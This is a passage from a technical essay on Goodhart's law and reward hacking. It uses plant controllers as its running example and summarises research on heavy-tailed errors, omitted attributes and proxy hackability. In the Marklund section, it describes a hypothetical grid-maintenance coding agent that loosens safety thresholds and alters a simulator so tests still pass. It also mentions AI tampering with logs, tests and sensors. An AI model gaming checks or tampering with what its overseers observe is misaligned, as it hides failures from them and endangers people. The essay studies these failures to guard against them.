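The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers rewards that are heavy-tailed under the old policy, meaning that the chance of the reward exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. It proves that for any average reward and any limit above zero on the KL divergence from the old policy, however small, some policy reaches that average within that limit.

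A worked case shows how. Under the old policy, a reward above some large t has probability 1/t². The new policy chooses such rewards with probability 10/t and leaves everything else in its old proportions. Every one of these rewards is above t, so together they raise the average by at least 10. If the 1/t² rule describes the whole distribution, the increase is about 20. The KL cost is

(10/t) log(10t) + (1 − 10/t) log((1 − 10/t)/(1 − 1/t²))

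This is 0.0105 for t = 10,000 and 0.00015 for t = 1,000,000. In the second case, the new policy differs from the old one in about one choice in 100,000, yet the average reward rises by the same amount.

The penalty is small because it uses a logarithm. At t = 10,000, the new policy makes the extreme rewards 100,000 times more likely. The logarithm of that factor is only 11.5, and multiplying it by the new probability of these rewards, 0.001, gives a penalty of about 0.01. If the chance of a reward above t were e⁻ᵗ, the logarithm would be close to t, and the penalty would stay near 10 however large t became.

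Kwa and colleagues show that if the true goal is light-tailed under the old policy, a small divergence from that policy keeps the goal's average close to its old value. Heavy-tailed error can therefore produce an enormous reward with no gain in the goal, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. "Catastrophic" overstates the harm here, since the owner does about as well as under the old policy. But if rare accidents give the plant's profit a heavy tail of losses, the same construction works on the losses, and a policy that almost always copies the operators can have a ruinous average result.

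The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training raises the reward and the divergence together, which may still improve performance on the goal. They are more worried about training with a fixed cap on the divergence. In a toy model, the agent can adjust the quality of its normal answers, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme the exploited errors are. More extreme errors earn more reward, and Kwa and colleagues argue that the agent would let quality fall so that it could exploit them without exceeding the cap.

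### Changing the reward or the penalty

A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. An optimiser that treated every profit estimate above €4,500 as €4,500 would have no reason to look for a setting that reads €13,500. Kwa and colleagues warn that such clipping can also remove real information. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to take account of huge gains or losses. A plant could clip only the high estimates, since an implausible profit is probably an error but an extreme loss may be real.

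Another option is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that gives a larger penalty when rare events become much more likely. At order 2, a common choice, it is the logarithm of Σ P(x)²/Q(x). The penalty for the trick above is then about 4.6 at both values of t, instead of shrinking as t grows. The paper proves that a fixed cap on this divergence limits how much the reward can be inflated if the chance of a reward above x falls at least as fast as exp(−xᵏ), up to constants, for some positive k. This covers some heavy tails but not power laws, and limiting the reward doesn't ensure that the goal rises.

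### Light tails and independence

Optimisation works much better when the error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the goal and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the average goal value without limit. They obtain similar results for an optimiser that accepts everything above a threshold. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, raising the threshold increases the average value of an unlimited goal without limit. If the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average goal value returns to its ordinary level as the threshold rises. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier informal treatment of independent error, advises that "you can go full speed ahead" with light-tailed error but "shouldn't optimize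 too hard" with heavy-tailed error.

The threshold result also helps with a question that El-Mhamdi and Hoang left open. For an evenly spread goal and log-normal error (error whose logarithm is normal), their numerical computations showed the goal rising, falling and then rising to a new high, but they had no proof and doubted that the computations were reliable. Log-normal error is subexponential, so the threshold result implies that the goal must return to its ordinary average under enough pressure, even if the second rise is real.

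Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. A weaker condition, that the error averages zero at every value of the goal, is not enough to keep the goal rising, even with light tails. In their counterexample, the goal is normal with variance 1. Options within one standard deviation of the average have normal errors with variance 4, and all other options have no error. A very high reading then almost always comes from a mediocre option with a large error, because options whose true value is that high are much rarer. Kwa and colleagues say the average goal tends to 0, but the limit should be 1, because the best of the mediocre options need the smallest errors to reach a high reading. The average goal still stops rising, so their point stands.

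This is the problem of unequal noise again. A plant would have it if its few excellent settings were well studied and its ordinary ones were not.

### Errors that move with the goal

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and work through two cases. They also change the definitions, which makes the two papers easy to misread together. Their labels depend mainly on where the average goal goes as the threshold on M rises:

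- no Goodhart effect, if M and G stay positively correlated and the goal approaches its maximum;
- benign, if the correlation goes to zero but the goal still approaches its maximum;
- weak, if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum;
- strong, if the goal falls to its minimum.

In the 2024 paper, "strong" meant only a negative correlation among the top scorers. The power-law profit example is strong by that definition but weak by the newer one, because the average true profit ends at €3,500, above the minimum of €3,000.

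| Goal and error | Average goal under growing pressure | 2024 term | 2025 term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | Rises without limit | Very weak | Benign |
| Evenly spread goal, exponential error | Levels off below the maximum | Weak | Weak |
| Evenly spread goal, power-law error | Peaks, then returns to the ordinary average | Strong | Weak |
| Error with the heaviest tail at the worst options | Falls without limit | Infinite | Strong |

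Majka and El-Mhamdi's first case has a normal goal and a normal error that may be correlated. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. For a high threshold m, the average goal among the options that pass is about

(a + c)m / (a + b + 2c)

The assumption that the goal varies more than the error makes a + c positive, so the goal rises without limit and the effect is benign. The sum a + c has the same sign as the ordinary correlation between M and G. In the normally distributed case, a proxy that is positively correlated with the goal across all options therefore cannot become harmful under optimisation pressure, whether or not the error is independent of the goal.

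They report that a negative covariance leads to a higher average goal. This is true when the threshold is the same, but a negative covariance also narrows the spread of M, so fewer options pass. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the formula gives a goal of 1.0m when c is −0.25 and 0.71m when c is +0.25. If the optimiser instead keeps the same fraction of options in each case, the positive covariance gives a goal about 9% higher.

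The second case has a heavy-tailed error that is largest where the goal is lowest. The goal is exponential with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0. For an option with goal g, the error exceeds x with probability

exp(−g((x/η)ᵇ⁻¹ − 1))

where η is the smallest possible error, and b here sets the shape of the tail, with a larger b meaning a lighter tail. An option with a goal near zero can have an enormous error, while an option with a high goal almost never does. A plant would have the same problem if its analyser mistook a worthless by-product for product, since the settings that made the most by-product could then show the highest yields.

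When the threshold m is high, nearly every option that passes does so because of its error, and the average goal among the passing options is about (η/m)ᵇ⁻¹. This average falls towards zero as m rises, so the effect is strong by the 2025 definition. It falls faster when b is larger, so a lighter tail is worse. With η = 1 and m = 1,000, the average goal is about one millionth for b = 3 and one billionth for b = 4.

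This is the opposite of the result in the independent case, but it again comes from comparing the tails at an equal threshold. Very large errors are rarer with a lighter tail, so an option needs a goal even closer to zero to produce one, and far fewer options pass. The fraction that passes is also about (η/m)ᵇ⁻¹, or one in a million for b = 3 and one in a billion for b = 4. If the optimiser lowers the threshold to 100 in the lighter-tailed case, it again keeps one option in a million, and the average goal of those options is again one millionth. When the same fraction is kept, the shape of the tail makes no difference, and the harm comes from the link between bad options and large errors.

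### Finding out which tail applies

The theorems help an owner only if someone can tell which one applies. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can do this for general-purpose AI, because developers cannot write down the true goal and so cannot measure the discrepancy or its tail. They acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions, but still treat strong Goodhart as a plausible default because the discrepancy can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy does not constrain. They conclude that developers need a limit on optimisation. An unknown tail is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the harmful case is the usual one. Kwa and colleagues' measurements of two reward models mostly suggested light tails.

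Engineers at a plant are in a better position because they can check an analyser against a laboratory. These checks are good for estimating ordinary errors but much less useful for rare ones. If 300 independent comparisons find no gross error, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. A search over 1,000 settings could then include ten gross errors, and the optimiser would probably pick one of them. The laboratory also checks only yield, so it cannot detect rare, large values of an omitted cost.

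Making the tail lighter is often easier than measuring it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that an average of several measures is as heavy-tailed as the most heavy-tailed of them, and they recommend robust statistics instead. The simplest example is the median of three readings. With the power-law error from the table, a single estimate is more than €1,000 too high about once in a thousand times. If three estimates are independent, their average is that far off about once in 6,500 times. Their median is that far off about three times in a million, because at least two of the three estimates must be more than €1,000 too high.

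### A recommender that changes its user

El-Mhamdi and Hoang expect heavy-tailed discrepancies where an algorithm changes the environment it acts on, and they illustrate this with a small simulation. A recommender offers a user one item in each of 100 rounds. Each item is a number, and the user initially prefers items near 0.2. After each item, the user says whether a larger or smaller number would be better, and in round t the recommender moves ω/t in that direction. The designer chooses ω, which scales the steps.

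The user's preference drifts towards the items already seen. It is a weighted average of those items and the original preference, which counts as much as a fixed number of items. That number is 50 in the proxy but 5 in the true goal, so after ten rounds the original preference has a weight of 83% in the proxy and 33% in the true goal. The simulation has no measurement noise, and the proxy differs from the goal only in this constant.

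El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 values of ω and computed the user's total satisfaction under both assumptions. The proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The highest proxy value was 61,099, at ω = 0.19, where the goal was 986. The highest attainable goal value was 56,539, at ω = 0.31. A designer who chose the highest proxy score would get less than 2% of the available satisfaction.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the example as suggestive, not compelling, evidence. The scoring formula is another reason for caution, because it could produce rare, huge scores even if the user's preference did not drift. Satisfaction in each round is 1/(0.00001 + the squared distance between item and preference), so an exact match scores 100,000, while a miss of 0.1 scores about 100. One nearly exact match can therefore account for most of a total near 60,000. El-Mhamdi and Hoang report no run without the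 drift, so the simulation cannot separate the effect of the drift from that of the formula.

They argue more broadly that tests on fixed data cannot detect this kind of failure, because the data do not respond to the algorithm. An engineer who tests a controller on last year's plant records has the same difficulty, because the catalyst in those records aged at the temperatures the operators chose and will age differently at the temperatures the controller sets.

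## The theory of what a proxy leaves out

Past records can hide a cost even when every measurement in them is exact. Suppose a plant has one set point, u, which the controller can place anywhere from 0 to 10. The proxy M is output, and it equals u. The goal G is profit after wear. Up to a set point of 6, running harder causes no extra wear, so G also equals u. Above 6, each further unit of output causes wear that costs three units, and no instrument records it:

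G = u, if u is 6 or less

G = u − 3(u − 6), if u is above 6

The operators have always kept the set point u between 0 and 6, and in their records output and profit have a correlation of exactly 1. Profit peaks at 6 and is back to zero at 9. A controller that maximises output will nevertheless move u to 10, where output is 10 and profit is −2, so the owner would have done better to leave the plant at 0.

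The remedies for noise don't help here, because the reading is exact. Averaging has no error to remove, and shrinkage leaves the reading unchanged. A held-out measurement of output at 10 would only confirm that output is 10. More records from the old range would make the engineer more confident without revealing the problem. Inspecting the equipment after a period at 7, where profit is 4 rather than 7, would reveal it, but only if someone thought to inspect it.

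### How optimisation drains what the proxy ignores

Designers can seldom list everything an owner cares about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares them to people drafting contracts, who must also turn intentions into workable terms. It counts an AI as misaligned whenever the reward function behind its choices differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. Every controller tuned for yield is misaligned in that sense, so it is more useful to ask when the difference does significant harm.

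*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes, each of which raises the owner's utility as it increases. Each attribute has a minimum, and all share a limited capacity, so past some point more of one means less of another. The proxy rises with J of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. The agent changes the world step by step, within the capacity, so that the proxy either reaches its highest possible value or grows without limit.

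Their first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly without lowering the proxy, and use the freed capacity to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy would then rise, so the state could not have been final.

This need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be acceptable. A second theorem gives the conditions for serious harm. It concerns the set of feasible states whose utility is at or above a given level. If this set is bounded for every level, fully optimising any incomplete proxy can push utility below any level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. If the set is unbounded for some level, an agent can fully optimise at least one incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to that level.

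In the second case, suppose a unit of output and a unit of catalyst life each add one unit of utility and use one unit of capacity, and the capacity is ten. The agent can then trade catalyst life for output indefinitely, and total utility stays at ten. The trade does harm only if the rate of exchange gets worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the capacity that increase uses. The theorem's condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows and some technical requirements are met.

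They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its owner cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, and the agent raises the first two equally.

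| Stage | Each counted attribute | Each omitted attribute | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Raising the proxy from 14 to its maximum of 14.14 is little more than the last 1% of the agent's total gain in the proxy, but it accounts for almost a third of the fall in true utility from its peak. An agent that stopped at 14 would avoid that part of the loss.

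The loss in this example is also limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say the example meets the conditions of their second theorem, but it doesn't fully fit the model. A sum of squares rises with an attribute only while the attribute is above zero, so the agent gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero, and true utility falls no further than 14.14. Utility can fall without limit only if an attribute can keep falling and freeing capacity.

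An owner can use this to decide which omissions to worry about. Ruining a catalyst is expensive, but the loss is limited to a replacement and perhaps an unplanned shutdown. Losing the reactor's safety margin against runaway overheating would be much worse. Many other quantities, such as the condition of the paint on the railings, can be left out safely because the controller cannot raise yield by neglecting them.

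### Holding things constant and checking often

One of the three remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to make the agent keep every attribute the proxy omits at its starting value. The designer can then set the proxy equal to true utility with those values filled in, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to protect a large and unknown set of attributes. In the wear example, a rule against any extra wear would stop the controller at 6, but an owner who could enforce that rule would already know about the wear.

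Another remedy is for the owner to review the state of the world at fixed intervals and either keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off. This doesn't help against the worst possible agent, which could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute between reviews for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the owner's safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which sacrifices omitted attributes only when doing so raises the proxy. If the proxy counts the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, small enough steps by an efficient agent always raise true utility.

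In the recommender example, an attribute of size s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so revenue and engagement are the right pair for the proxy to count. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal at 0.1, and the owner should stop the agent. The guarantee holds only if the agent moves slowly compared with the time between reviews and doesn't interfere with them.

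The third remedy combines the other two. At each review, the owner tells the agent to trade only between the most and least sensitive attributes and to hold everything else constant. In the model, this leads to the best possible state, but it requires the assumptions of both methods.

Reviews work only if the owner can see the omitted attributes in time. A monthly inspection could catch a slow loss of cooling capacity, but not catalyst damage that takes two years to show.

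### Proxies that can never mislead

Instead of repairing a bad proxy, a designer might look for one that is safe to optimise in any direction. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict definition of such a proxy. A proxy and a goal are hackable if, among the policies available, there are two for which

expected M is higher under the second policy, and expected G is lower.

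If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and no increase in the expected proxy can ever lower the expected goal.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. The weights matter too. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy that counts them equally is still unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher under the proxy than cleaning the kitchen alone, although those two rooms are worth only 2.5 together.

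The robot can follow only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the goal does. The result changes when the agent can also vary the probabilities of its actions continuously. If the available policies include every small variation around some policy, and the goal isn't constant, an unhackable proxy must either be constant or rank all the policies exactly as the goal does.

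A plant that can divide its time between settings shows why. Suppose there are three settings:

| Setting | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

The proxy and the goal rank the three settings identically. But a plant that spends half its time at A and half at C averages 1.5 on both, which is worse than B on the proxy and better than B on the goal, so the pair is hackable. If the plant can divide its time between settings in any proportion, the only useful proxy that is unhackable is a fixed amount plus a positive multiple of the goal.

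The theorem still applies when the agent is restricted to policies that score almost as well as possible on the proxy, or to almost deterministic policies. In the wear example, the set points from 9 to 10 all score within one unit of the proxy's maximum, but the proxy ranks them in the reverse order of the goal. Limiting u to between 0 and 6 works better, because the proxy equals the goal there, which makes the pair unhackable.

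Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts a pair of policies even if no optimiser would move from one to the other. In the three-setting plant, the proxy is hackable even though a controller that maximises it selects C, which is also the owner's best choice.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), which starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the goal are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the goal than the reference policy. The proxy in the wear example is hackable by this definition. If the reference policy draws set points evenly from 0 to 6, the correlation is 1 and average profit is 3, against −2 for the controller. This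 comparison is more relevant to an owner deciding whether to install a controller, because the reference policy can be the way the plant runs now.

### Why noise weakens incentives for people but not machines

Economists studied this problem earlier, in contracts with employees. Their standard linear model gives a formula for how strongly to reward a noisy measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) extended the model to workers with several tasks. The formula depends on workers' aversion to risk, so it does not automatically apply to controllers.

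A worker chooses an effort e, which produces output worth e to the owner and costs the worker ce²/2. The owner sees only e plus noise with variance σ², and pays a fixed sum plus a share β of this measured output. The worker dislikes risk, with a strength r, and so treats the variability of the pay as a cost of rβ²σ²/2. The derivation takes three steps:

1. The worker maximises βe − ce²/2, and therefore chooses e = β/c.
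2. The total gain to owner and worker is the output minus both costs, which comes to β/c − β²/(2c) − rβ²σ²/2.
3. This is highest where its slope is zero, at 1/c − β/c − rβσ² = 0.

The best incentive strength is therefore

β = 1/(1 + r c σ²)

If r c σ² is 1, the worker's best share of the measured output is 0.5. Cutting the noise variance to a quarter of its value raises the best share to 0.8.

Noise affects this formula only through r. The owner has to compensate the worker for an uncertain income, and a weaker incentive reduces that compensation. A controller that maximises its expected score has an r of zero, so the best β is 1 however noisy the measure is. β may not matter to a machine at all, because halving every score does not change which setting scores highest unless the controller weighs the score against something else, such as a penalty for moving.

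Measurement noise can still harm a controller's choices when it is unequal or heavy-tailed, but this formula does not describe those mechanisms. An owner who dislikes volatile profits should include volatility in the goal, since reducing the controller's reward because the analyser is noisy would not do so.

The formula does not reliably predict real contracts either. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reports that research has found no convincing relationship between performance pay and measured uncertainty. In a range of occupations, greater uncertainty went with stronger incentives, the opposite of what the formula predicts.

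### Incentives on a distorted measure

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two parameters, risk and distortion. Risk is the noise in the formula above. Distortion is the extent to which the measure rewards a different mix of actions from the one the owner wants. Distortion matters even when the agent is indifferent to risk, so this half of the theory does apply to machines.

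Suppose an agent can take several kinds of action, and the list a gives the amount of each. The list f gives the value to the owner of one unit of each action, and the list g gives the effect of one unit on the measure. The total value is f·a and the measure is g·a, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The length of g, written |g|, is the square root of g·g. The actions have a real cost equal to half the sum of the squared amounts.

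An agent that receives β times the measure and bears the cost chooses a = βg. The net gain is then

β(f·g) − β²|g|²/2

This is highest at β* = f·g/|g|², where it equals (f·g)²/(2|g|²). With a perfect measure the agent would choose a = f and the net gain would be |f|²/2. Dividing one by the other gives

attainable share of value = (f·g)²/(|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ

where θ is the angle between f and g. If the measure rewards actions in exactly the right proportions, θ is zero and the whole value is attainable. If the angle is 90°, nothing is.

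For example, suppose a controller can push the reaction harder or take more care of the catalyst. Each is worth one unit to the owner, but only pushing harder affects the measured yield. Then f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0), the angle is 45°, and no choice of β can capture more than half the available value. If the engineer adds an indicator of catalyst condition that registers only half the true effect, g becomes (1, 0.5) and the attainable share rises to 90%. A crude measure of an omitted quantity can therefore help far more than a more precise measure of yield.

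The net gain is a quadratic in β that equals zero at β = 0 and β = 2β*, so an incentive more than twice the best strength, β*, is worse than no incentive. With the yield-only measure, β* is 1, and the net gain is 0.5 at β = 1, zero at β = 2 and −1.5 at β = 3.

For a machine, this last result holds only if the quadratic cost is real. If the cost is instead an artificial penalty that a designer added to keep the controller near its old settings, relaxing it does the owner no direct harm, and in the model the value keeps rising with β as long as f·g is positive. If the cost is real and the measure is undistorted, a β of 2 means that the controller gives the cost half its true weight. A controller that gives it less than half leaves the owner worse off than having no controller.

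The angle also differs from the correlation in past records, which may come from something the controller cannot change, such as feed quality. The angle depends only on how the controller's actions affect yield and profit, so an engineer has to learn it by changing the settings and measuring both.

### A case for limiting capability

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that for a sufficiently capable agent, no practical amount of specification is enough. They study objectives that score outcomes but not the actions that lead to them. Their agent knows exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

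They compare the agent with two baselines. The first is the best average result from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the goal. For example, a humanoid robot with random controls falls over and lies still, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result of competently maximising an arbitrary objective, which they expect to be much worse because the agent would rearrange the world to suit that objective. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the two. The wear example is similar on a small scale, since a set point drawn at random from 0 to 10 earns 2.6 on average and the controller's choice earns −2.

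Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the goal, in bits, that a proxy needs if the agent's performance is to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ D/p

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the threshold and a coin whose probability of heads is roughly the second baseline. D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one acceptable outcome. That outcome may be unattainable, so the designer needs a list of about 1/p fallbacks.

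Marklund and colleagues suggest that for an agent that maintains a company's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of entries. Their formula gives such totals only under extreme assumptions. With a threshold of 0.5, a second baseline of 0.001 and a p of one in a billion, D is about 4 bits and the minimum is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. D alone could reach a terabyte only if the second baseline were below 2 to the power of minus 8 trillion. A designer may need far less information to distinguish acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones than to describe one outcome completely, which may well take terabytes.

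The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This rules out the generalisation that learned reward models rely on. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups, with equal values inside a group and unrelated values between groups. They argue that p need not rise much, because similar outcomes tend to be either all attainable or all unattainable. At a plant, however, "shut down and idle" is one large group that the controller can almost always reach, so p is close to 1 and the minimum falls to a few bits. The paper's claim that its results apply to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines" is broader than its theorems support.

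Marklund and colleagues' most relevant example for industry is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. They note that a designer can usually patch any one failure of this kind after identifying it, but it is difficult to list all of them beforehand.

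They propose limiting the agent's capability, and support this with a theorem they call Goldilocks' law. For any information budget, however small, there is some proxy within it and some level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than the best uninformed policy. The theorem requires only that the equally promising uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. The proof constructs a proxy by adding independent noise to a small multiple of the goal, and shows that the first slight increase in pressure helps.

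This doesn't show that mild pressure helps with a given proxy. In the wear example, the starting policy matters more than the amount of pressure. If the starting policy draws set points evenly from 0 to 10 and the controller gradually shifts probability towards higher output, average profit starts at 2.6 and falls from the first step, because the costly settings near the top gain the most probability. If the starting policy draws only from 0 to 6, the same shift raises average profit from 3 towards 6, and a KL penalty keeps the set points between 0 and 6.

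Limiting an industrial controller's capability is therefore sensible, mainly because an engineer can confine the set points to the region where records connect the proxy to the goal. This reason is simpler than the one in the theorem. In the wear example, profit falls by one unit for each unit the limit is too low and by two for each unit it is too high, so an engineer who is unsure should set it low.

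Marklund and colleagues recognise that limits also reduce the value an agent can produce. They suggest updating the proxy while the agent works, which resembles the regular reviews in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model and also depends on noticing harm in time. Marklund and colleagues leave open how far the theory applies to systems whose parameters are fixed after training, since these do not explicitly optimise anything while in use. This matters less for RTO and MPC, which solve an optimisation problem every cycle.

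### Five patterns of exploitation

Each of these patterns is the highest-scoring choice under a particular condition, so an agent can follow it without understanding what its owner wants. An engineer can often check whether that condition holds before switching a controller on.

A controller runs to a limit if the proxy is still rising there. This is normal and often profitable, but it does harm when the limit is in the wrong place or missing. Engineers usually keep the controller a margin short of known limits to allow for noise, a practice called back-off, but this doesn't protect against crossing a limit that nobody has entered into the controller.

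An agent can gain from rare extreme actions when heavy-tailed scores outweigh the penalty for unusual behaviour, or because of the shape of the reward. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) studies an agent that can make its output more variable without changing the average. To deter this, the owner has to offer a contract under which each extra unit of output adds no more to the agent's utility than the one before. If the agent is indifferent to risk and the owner cannot make it pay for losses, a linear reward is the most profitable for the owner. A plant would encourage gambling if it gave its controller a bonus for every hour with a yield above 85%. The controller would earn no bonus by holding the yield at 84%, but could earn it half the time by alternating between 80% and 88%, which gives the same average yield.

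Influencing the sensor is optimal when it raises the reading with less effort than improving the process would. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) put tampering with tools, logs, tests and observation channels at the last of four levels of reward hacking, and expect more of it as optimisation pressure grows. A simple controller could tamper with its sensor by accident. Suppose it also sets the temperature of the line that carries samples to the analyser. Cooling the line might make a heavy by-product condense on the way, so that the remaining sample looks purer. A controller that learns by trial and error would then find that cooling the line raises measured yield.

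A controller postpones a cost when the cost falls outside the period it considers, or when discounting makes it negligible. Suppose a controller gives each hour 0.999 times the weight of the hour before. Running hotter earns an extra €200 an hour but destroys equipment worth €10 million after a year. The extra earnings over the year total about €1.75 million, so the owner loses about €8.25 million. In the controller's calculation, the earnings are worth about €200,000 and the equipment about €1,600, so it runs hotter.

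| Pattern | Example | Condition that makes it optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Running to a limit | Raising the set point to 10 in the wear example | The proxy is still rising when the controller reaches the limit |
| Starving an unmeasured quantity | Wearing out the catalyst to gain yield | Reducing the quantity releases something that raises the proxy, and the proxy charges less for the reduction than it gains |
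| Rare extreme actions | Alternating between 80% and 88% to earn an hourly bonus | The reward rises more than in proportion to output, or heavy-tailed scores outweigh the penalty for unusual actions |
| Influencing the sensor | Cooling the sample line so that by-product condenses | The controller can change the reading directly, at a lower cost to its score than a real improvement |
| Postponing cost past the horizon | Running hotter until the equipment fails in a year | The gain within the horizon exceeds the part of the cost that the controller still counts after its cut-off or discounting |

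## The theory of optimising a plant with a wrong model

A proxy that leaves nothing out can still lead a controller to the wrong settings, because the controller has to use a model to predict profit at settings the plant has not tried. If the model is wrong, the settings with the highest predicted profit may not be the most profitable. To isolate this problem, suppose for now that the plant has exact measurements of everything that matters.

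### Why holding a set point is not enough

A temperature loop set to 340 °C adjusts the heating until the thermometer reads 340 °C. If cold feed lowers the temperature, the loop brings it back to 340 °C. Suppose that the most profitable temperature is 352 °C, and that running x degrees away from it costs x² euros an hour. The loop still holds the plant at 340 °C because it has no information about profit, so the plant loses €144 an hour even though its temperature control works perfectly.

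Bonvin and Srinivasan, in *On the Use of Models for Dynamic Real-Time Optimization*, note that control can work well with a poor model because feedback offsets the model's errors. An optimum calculated from a model lacks this correction. Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers*, classify offline optimisation as feedforward, meaning that the result of applying the calculated optimum is never used to correct the calculation.

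### Two-step real-time optimisation

The usual form of RTO does use plant measurements, but it uses them to improve the model. Each cycle has four stages:

1. The plant runs at the current set points until it is steady.
2. The software adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions match the measurements.
3. An optimiser finds the most profitable set points for the updated model.
4. The plant moves to those set points, and the cycle starts again.

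Engineers call this the two-step approach, after the fitting and the optimising. According to Bonvin and Srinivasan, it works well if some choice of parameters makes the model behave like the plant and the plant's operation varies enough to reveal those parameters. They add that plants rarely meet these conditions.

Suppose software uses a wrong model to optimise a reactor's feed rate, u. In hundreds of euros an hour, revenue is 20u − u². The u² term is subtracted because a higher feed rate leaves the material less time to react. Feed costs 8u, so profit is 12u − u², which peaks at 36 when u is 6. The engineer's model has the right feed cost but only half the true penalty for a high feed rate. It predicts revenue of θu − 0.5u², and the software refits the parameter θ in every cycle. The optimiser then picks u = θ − 8, which maximises predicted profit.

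| Feed rate | Measured revenue | Fitted θ | Actual profit | Next feed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 18 | 32 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 15 | 20 | 7 |
| 7 | 91 | 16.5 | 35 | 8.5 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 8 | 96 | 16 | 32 | 8 |

The cycles settle at a feed rate of 8, where the plant earns revenue of 96, the same as at the start. The model also predicts 96 there, so the fit is perfect. More accurate measurements would not help, because the example has no noise.

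Mandur and Budman (2015) explain in *Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch* that the fitted parameters change from one operating point to the next to make up for the error in the model's structure. This makes the model accurate near the point of the fit, but it can still get the slope of profit wrong, and in the worst case even its sign. At a feed rate of 7, for instance, the refitted model predicts that profit will rise by 1.5 for each extra unit of feed, when it actually falls by 2.

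An engineer could get some warning from the fitted parameter. In the example, θ moves between 15 and 18 although nothing in the plant has changed, which suggests that the model has the wrong structure. But θ moves less as the cycles settle, and in a real plant it would also move with feed quality and catalyst age.

### Model adequacy

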